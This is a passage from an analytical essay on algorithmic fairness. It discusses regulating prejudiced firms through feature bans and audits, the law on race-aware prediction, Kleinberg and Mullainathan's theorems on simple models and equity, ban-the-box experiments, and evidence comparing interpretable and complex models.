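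The working paper also assumes that the training data are a random sample of the population. Bail records violate this assumption, because a court learns whether defendants fail to appear only if a judge has released them. In their shorter article, Rambachan and colleagues explain that this selection can reverse a bias. If judges release Black defendants only when their risk is especially low, the released Black defendants will be lower-risk than the released White ones, and a predictor trained on released defendants will favour Black defendants.

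### When firms make the decisions

So far the planner has trained the predictor and set the cutoffs herself. In the second half of the working paper, she regulates firms that do the hiring. Some firms are prejudiced, meaning they count disadvantaged workers' output at less than its full value. The regulator cannot tell which firms are prejudiced or which features predict productivity in each job. She can only ban features from hiring rules.

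If a regulator bans only the use of race, a prejudiced firm has a reason to use anything correlated with race. Suppose two applicants have the same predicted productivity, 0.60, but 10% of applicants from the first one's neighbourhood are disadvantaged, compared with 60% from the second's. A firm that values disadvantaged workers' output at half scores the first applicant at $0.60\times(0.9+0.1\times0.5)=0.57$ and the second at $0.60\times(0.4+0.6\times0.5)=0.42$. The firm uses neighbourhood to reject the second applicant, even though it has no bearing on productivity here.

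Banning neighbourhood would stop this, but it would also prevent honest firms from using neighbourhood where it predicts performance. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility tradeoff. Because one set of bans has to cover the whole market, some discrimination remains whenever prejudice is strong enough to change firms' rankings.

If firms that use algorithms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can use the data and training procedure to work out which features predict productivity at each firm. She then allows those features and bans the rest, along with race itself. In the model, this reduces discrimination to zero.

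The predictive features also correlate with race, but prejudiced firms cannot exploit them because of the disadvantage condition, which assumes that the disadvantaged group's share falls steadily as productivity rises. Suppose applicants with one set of features have a predicted productivity of 0.80 and 20% of them are disadvantaged, while applicants with another set have a predicted productivity of 0.60 and 50% are disadvantaged. A prejudiced firm that values disadvantaged applicants at half their predicted productivity would score the two groups at 0.72 and 0.45, so it would rank them in the same order as an honest firm. If it could see race, it would score a disadvantaged applicant from the first group at 0.40, below an advantaged applicant from the second at 0.60.

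In the model, disclosing only the decision rule achieves nothing. The regulator would see that a firm uses neighbourhood but not whether neighbourhood predicts productivity at that firm, so she would face the same tradeoff as before.

The result rests on strong assumptions:

- Once a firm knows the predictive features, race tells it nothing more about productivity. The features also never reveal race with certainty.
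- The disadvantage condition holds at every firm.
- The regulator wants what an honest firm wants. She opposes discrimination but puts no extra weight on the disadvantaged group.
- She and the firms agree on the outcome of interest and on how the measured outcome relates to it.
- Firms discriminate only out of distaste for a group, and otherwise comply with the bans in good faith.
- The training data are large and representative enough to reveal what predicts productivity, and an audit passes that knowledge on in full.

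The first assumption excludes the case where a race-aware predictor is most useful, when test scores or grades mean different things in different groups. So the claim that firms may use every predictive feature is narrower than it sounds, and it doesn't extend the earlier argument for including race. The fourth assumption excludes the health-care algorithm if the hospitals really wanted to predict cost, since an audit would then have found the algorithm working as intended.

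### People who use the predictions

A regulator also learns less from an audit when a person makes the final decision. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) model a person who exaggerates the difference between two groups and then sees a prediction. If the prediction is an average over both groups, the person revises both estimates equally, and in the simplest version of the model the perceived gap does not change. A separate average for each group moves the perceived gap towards its true size. Withholding group membership from the algorithm can therefore increase disparities.

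They also ran an experiment in which participants estimated people's scores on a maths test from each person's age, gender and education and the average score of similar test-takers. When that average pooled men and women, participants rated women lower on average, although the women had done better. When the average was specific to each gender, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. The results are preliminary, and participants mostly seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than rating women lower than men with similar profiles.

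Human review did little to correct the health-care algorithm. Among patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from those same groups would have made it 26.9%.

In a *New York Times* article, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compares that study with an earlier one of his own. In the earlier study, published in 2004, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that a white-sounding name brought 50% more calls for interviews. They spent months faxing résumés and waiting for employers to call back, and the average bias they measured did not show which firms were biased. Testing the health-care algorithm was a routine statistical exercise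 by comparison. The algorithm was also easier to fix than human bias, since training people to overcome implicit bias appears to have modest effects at best.

He illustrates the contrast with a family portrait from his childhood, in which the faces were barely visible because the equipment had been set up for white skin. He writes that it is easier to fix such a camera than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. But his optimism depends on "proper regulation", which he thought the United States lacked. He wanted companies to store the data used to build and test their algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine them.

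Without that access, discrimination by algorithm can be hard to find too. Obermeyer and colleagues had an unusual dataset that included the algorithm's inputs and predictions as well as the eventual outcomes. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier research that pooled a vendor's data had found minimal adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that about 26% of Black applicants' applications had gone to positions where outcomes were unequal enough to count as adverse impact against Black applicants under US employment law standards. They describe themselves as the only independent group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale, and blame poor access to data. This supports Mullainathan's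 case for disclosure, but it also means that his comparison describes what regulation could make possible more than what outsiders can usually do.

### What the law allows

A designer who follows the economists' advice uses race both as an input to the predictor and in setting the cutoffs. A designer could do either without the other, and American law restricts both.

The law is clearer on separate cutoffs. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. A college may still consider an applicant's account of how race has affected their life, if it bears on their character or abilities, but it cannot set a lower cutoff for a whole racial group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs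 on the basis of race or sex.

In the admissions ruling, the Court also objected to using race as a stereotype or as a negative. The ruling did not concern a statistical predictor, but a race-aware predictor gives applicants with the same school record different predictions depending on their race. A college would probably struggle to defend that by arguing that it improves accuracy. Federal credit rules also bar lenders from using race to assess borrowers.

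Under the separate doctrine of disparate impact in federal employment law, an employer can be liable for a neutral criterion that disproportionately excludes a group unless the employer can justify it as job-related. This rule resembles the regulator's ban on features that don't predict productivity. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for recipients of its funding. Workers can still sue under the employment statute, which neither step repealed. In the economists' model, though, weaker enforcement without audits would leave prejudiced firms freer to use proxies.

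The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses a third use of race, which is checking a system for bias. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, including many used in admissions, hiring and lending, process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The article would allow a comparison like the one Obermeyer and colleagues made, but it doesn't authorise separate cutoffs. The duty to delete also fits poorly with a predictor that needs the race of every new applicant.

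## Deciding how simple the model may be

So far the college has been free to use every feature that improves the prediction, but in practice designers often use far fewer. Admissions officers and applicants struggle to follow a model with dozens of inputs, and a short rule is easier to explain and audit. Each extra feature also costs money to collect. With limited data, a simpler model may predict better because it is less likely to fit noise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask how much equity a designer gives up by simplifying the model.

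### Simple models and the assumptions about them

Each applicant in their model has a list of yes-or-no features and belongs to an advantaged group $A$ or a disadvantaged group $D$. The function $f(x)$ gives the true productivity of someone with features $x$, not an estimate.

A simple model sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and the model assigns everyone in a cell the cell's average productivity. At least one cell must mix people of different productivity, or the model would simplify nothing. This definition covers variable selection, in which the designer drops some features. It also covers decision trees, which sort applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions and put everyone with the same answers in one cell. Group membership may be one of the features.

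One of the theorems' three assumptions is that group membership has no effect on productivity among people with the same features. This rules out applicants like P and Q, for whom the same test score meant different things in different groups, so the theorems don't depend on the earlier argument for a race-aware predictor.

Another is the disadvantage condition, familiar from the model of regulated firms. To state it exactly, let $\rho(x)$ be the number of $A$-applicants with features $x$ for every $D$-applicant with those features. The condition is that

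$$f(x)>f(x')\;\Longrightarrow\;\rho(x)>\rho(x'),$$

so $D$'s share falls with every step up in productivity. The remaining assumption is technical. It excludes coincidences in which two different sets of applicants have exactly the same average productivity.

### A better model than any simple one

The first theorem is that every simple model has a replacement that is at least as good in both efficiency and equity at every admission rate, and strictly better in both at some rate. A planner should therefore prefer the replacement regardless of how much she cares about equity.

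The easiest case is a model with a single cell, which amounts to admitting people at random. A better rule first admits the $D$-applicants with the most productive combination of features. They are more productive than the average applicant, so a small class becomes more productive and includes a larger share of people from $D$.

The general proof does the same thing inside a cell. If a cell mixes people of different productivity and includes both groups, the designer can move some of its most productive $D$-applicants forward. The hard case is a model whose cells of mixed productivity each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use the disadvantage condition to prove that such a model must somewhere rank $A$-applicants above $D$-applicants with identical features. Correcting this for a few people improves both efficiency and equity. The correction may move only a tiny fraction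 of applicants, so the guaranteed improvement may be small.

### An example with two features

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two features. To put numbers on it, suppose there are 1,000 applicants, half from each group. Applicants with both features have a productivity of 1. Everyone else's productivity is close to 0, but it is slightly higher with only the first feature than with only the second, and lowest with neither. $A$-applicants have the first feature with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8. For $D$-applicants, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2.

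| Features | $A$-applicants | $D$-applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 360 | 10 |
| First only | 90 | 40 |
| Second only | 40 | 90 |
| Neither | 10 | 360 |

A college that looks only at the first feature chooses at random among the 500 applicants who have it. Of these, 370 have both features and 50 belong to $D$. So at any admission rate up to 50%, the class has an average productivity of 0.74, and 10% of its students belong to $D$.

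Suppose the college instead admits the ten $D$-applicants with both features first, then chooses at random among the other 490. At a 10% admission rate, average productivity rises to about 0.76 and the share from $D$ to about 17%. At a 37% rate, the figures are only 0.742 and 10.6%. At 50%, nothing changes, because both rules admit the same 500 people.

A fully accurate ranking would not have this effect. At a 37% admission rate, it would admit exactly the 370 applicants with both features. Average productivity would be 1, but only 2.7% of the class would come from $D$, compared with 10% under the one-feature rule. So a simple rule can be fairer than the most accurate one. The theorem shows only that some more complex model is both fairer and more accurate than the simple rule.

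The better rule works because it puts ten $D$-applicants ahead of 360 equally qualified $A$-applicants. No rule that ignores group membership could do the same here. At a 50% rate, the one-feature rule already admits the 500 most productive applicants, so a replacement that is never worse must admit the same 500. Among them, 31% of those with only the first feature belong to $D$, compared with 2.7% of those with both. Putting the better-qualified people first, regardless of group, would therefore lower the share from $D$.

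This matters because the law may forbid the better rule, as it does when the rule uses race in American college admissions. A college that cannot consider group membership faces a real tradeoff between the simple rule and the accurate one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that the groups could instead be defined by geography or past schooling, which colleges often consider. They also argue that regulators should know the downsides of a ban before they impose it.

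### How simplicity creates a reason to discriminate

The second theorem concerns models that ignore group membership and pool people of different productivity. If a decision-maker splits every cell of such a model by group, efficiency rises at one or more admission rates and never falls, while equity falls at one or more rates and never rises.

In the example, 360 of the 450 $A$-applicants with the first feature also have the second, so their average productivity is 0.80. Only ten of the 50 $D$-applicants with the first feature also have the second, so their average is 0.20. A college that wants only efficiency would admit the $A$-applicants with the first feature first. At a 45% admission rate, its class would have an average productivity of 0.80 and nobody from $D$. If the college could see both features, knowing an applicant's group would not help it predict productivity.

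Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagine a college that stops reading admissions essays. Disadvantaged applicants who can write an excellent essay lose a chance to show it. If disadvantaged applicants write fewer strong essays because they attended poorer schools, group membership also becomes a clue to the quality of the unread essays.

Group membership can even be more useful than a real qualification. Suppose that an applicant is qualified if they have at least two of three features, each of which has a probability of 0.9 in group $A$ and 0.1 in group $D$. The college admits half the applicants and can learn only one fact about each. If it picks people by one of the features, 91% of the class is qualified, compared with 97% if it admits everyone in group $A$. The numbers are invented, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the same result holds whenever the two probabilities are close enough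 to 1 and 0.

They connect simple models with stereotypes. People think in categories, a subject Mullainathan had written about in a 2000 working paper. A category such as "red cars" fixes some features and leaves the rest open, just as a cell in a simple model does. On this view, requiring an algorithm to be simple means asking it to build stereotypes from data. The comparison fits only stereotypes that are accurate on average, since each cell's value is the true average of its members.

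Kleinberg and Mullainathan's work is also linked to the economics of statistical discrimination, in which an employer who cannot observe a worker's skill uses group membership as a stand-in. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) separates two traditions, named after Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow. In Phelps's, the groups differ in skill or in how well signals such as education reveal it. In Arrow's, the employer's beliefs help produce the differences that confirm them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan are closer to Phelps, because their applicants' features are fixed. They treat an unobserved variable as one case of a simplified model, so the same incentive to use group membership can arise when an employer has the information but chooses not to use it.

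Removing the incentive does not always remove the disparity. In the model of *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021), the applicant's score already reflects the group's average, so the decision-maker gains nothing from knowing the group, and a ban on using it has no effect. Collecting more information, however, raises the acceptance rate of qualified people in the group with the lower average and leaves the other group's roughly unchanged.

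### When the theorems do not apply

The disadvantage condition is much stronger than a difference in averages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give this counterexample:

| Features | Productivity | $A$-applicants (% of pool) | $D$-applicants (% of pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 4 | 6 |
| First only | 0.60 | 6 | 2 |
| Second only | 0.20 | 6 | 7 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 34 | 35 |

Group $A$ has the higher average productivity, 0.1816 against 0.174. But $D$ has the higher average both among people with the first feature, 0.825 against 0.72, and among people without it, 0.05 against 0.047. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox. It is possible here because the most productive applicants come disproportionately from $D$, which violates the disadvantage condition.

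Both theorems then fail. No other model is both more efficient and more equitable than the simple model that uses the first feature and group membership. If a college that used only the first feature started using group membership too, it would favour $D$.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't know how far the condition can be weakened, and they don't test it on data. It has to hold for every pair of feature combinations, so I doubt it often holds exactly in a real applicant pool with many features.

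They also leave open the case of linear models, such as points scores, which add up weighted features. A linear model may give 0.6 to people whose average productivity is not 0.6, whereas a cell's value is always the true average for the people in it. This gap is sizeable because many risk scores in criminal justice are linear. It narrows if the designer replaces each points total with the average outcome of the people who have it, because a more general version of the first theorem covers any such pooling that ignores group membership.

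The most practical difficulty is that the theorems take the true function as known, while a real designer has to estimate it. In the two-feature example, the improvement depends on ten people in a thousand, so a college with 1,000 past records would have about ten from which to learn how well such people do. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations, and most would have no past cases. The college then has to pool people with different combinations, and the more complex model it can estimate may not be the one described in the theorem. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) studies a related problem in linear models with two groups. It finds that a model estimated from limited data, which often include far fewer people from one group, can depart from the tradeoff between fairness and accuracy that the planner intended.

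### Ban-the-box laws

Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite an experiment on "ban-the-box" laws as a real-world parallel to the second theorem. These laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They are meant to help people with records, and Black men in particular, but they also remove a feature that is correlated with race.

For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. The applicants were fictitious men of about 21 or 22 seeking entry-level jobs, mostly at shops and restaurants. They came in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and Agan and Starr assigned felony convictions at random.

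J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the callback rates. Employers who asked about records called back 13.4% of applicants without one and 8.2% of those with one. Among employers who had to remove the question, the results by race were:

| | Black applicants | White applicants | Gap |
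|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points |

Black applicants without a record lost callbacks, while White applicants with a record gained many.

The theorem predicts this pattern, but the mechanism seems partly different. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers overestimated how much conviction rates differ by race, whereas the decision-maker in the theorem uses accurate averages. Employers also ignored whether applicants had a high school diploma or a GED, the equivalency certificate. According to J-PAL, having a GED predicts a criminal record much better than race does. An employer trying only to recover the missing information would have used it.

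Evidence on employment is less clear than evidence on callbacks. Doleac and Hansen found that the laws reduced employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how that study coded the laws. The estimates hardly changed in the survey that Doleac and Hansen had used, but Burton and Wasser found no detectable effect in a much larger one. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, looked at a longer period and found no systematic association with the employment of less-educated men of any race. They suggest that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. The experiment remains good evidence about callbacks at the employers it covered, but it may be weak evidence about how many people end up in work.

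### The case for interpretable models

Defenders of simple models have reasons that the theorems leave out. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. When the features are meaningful and well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods and much simpler ones. Rudin's main example is a three-rule model that uses age and number of past crimes to predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

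People can also detect and debate bias more easily in a model they can read. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants will have at least one error in their record. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpretable results helped the team find and correct problems in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) sets out Rudin's proposal that people should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only after proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

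This is compatible with the theorems. If a few features contain nearly all the information, some model is still better than the simple one, but the improvement may be too small to justify a model that is harder to check. However, Rudin compares models by overall accuracy, which can hide mistakes about a small group, as it could with P and Q. The ten strong $D$-applicants in the two-feature example are only 1% of the pool.

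None of the recent empirical work on interpretability and fairness discussed here tests the first theorem's claim. A test would compare a simple model with a more complex one that can use group membership, and measure, at each admission rate, the average outcome and the disadvantaged group's share of those accepted.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. They compared a points score with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. On people released in 2019, the two were about equally accurate, at 70.0% and 70.7%, when reoffenders and non-reoffenders were given equal weight as groups. The largest gap in false positive rates between any two demographic groups was 2.5 points for the points score and 11.4 for CatBoost. Singh and Castillo conclude that these results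 undermine the case for replacing the prison service's current tool with a complex model. But on the training data the points score had the larger gap, 30.1 points compared with 17.8 for CatBoost, so its advantage may not be stable.

They also tried a rule that gives each prisoner the lowest risk score from a pool of 78 similar points scores. The false positive gap fell to 0.5 points and accuracy rose slightly to 70.6%. This loosely fits the first theorem, since a more complicated rule did better than a simple one on both accuracy and one measure of fairness. But the rule missed 31.1% of reoffenders, compared with 17.0% for the single score.

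Using American income data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that decision trees with only one or two levels of questions treat groups less unequally, and that unequal treatment grows with complexity before levelling off. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the paper infers unequal treatment from how much each feature contributes to people's predictions, rather than from counts of who would be accepted. A finding about acceptances wouldn't contradict it either, since in the two-feature example the most accurate model also admits fewer people from $D$ than the simple one.

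*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) examines recourse, the changes a rejected applicant would have to make to be accepted. Across five datasets, the gaps between groups were not systematically larger or smaller for logistic regression, a fairly simple method, than for two methods that combine many decision trees. In *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), shallow trees often lost only a little accuracy, and the size of the disparities depended heavily on which method the designer used to reduce them.

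The closest result in form is from Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021). In an application to consumer lending, they compared simple, fully transparent models with complex ones that a regulator checks using explanation tools designed for the purpose. The complex models were better for both the lender and the regulator. In their theory, this holds only when the two sides' interests are not too far apart and the best model is complex. The study supports the idea that complexity can benefit both sides, but it does not test the theorem's tradeoff, because the regulator's objective differs from the share of loans that go to a disadvantaged group.
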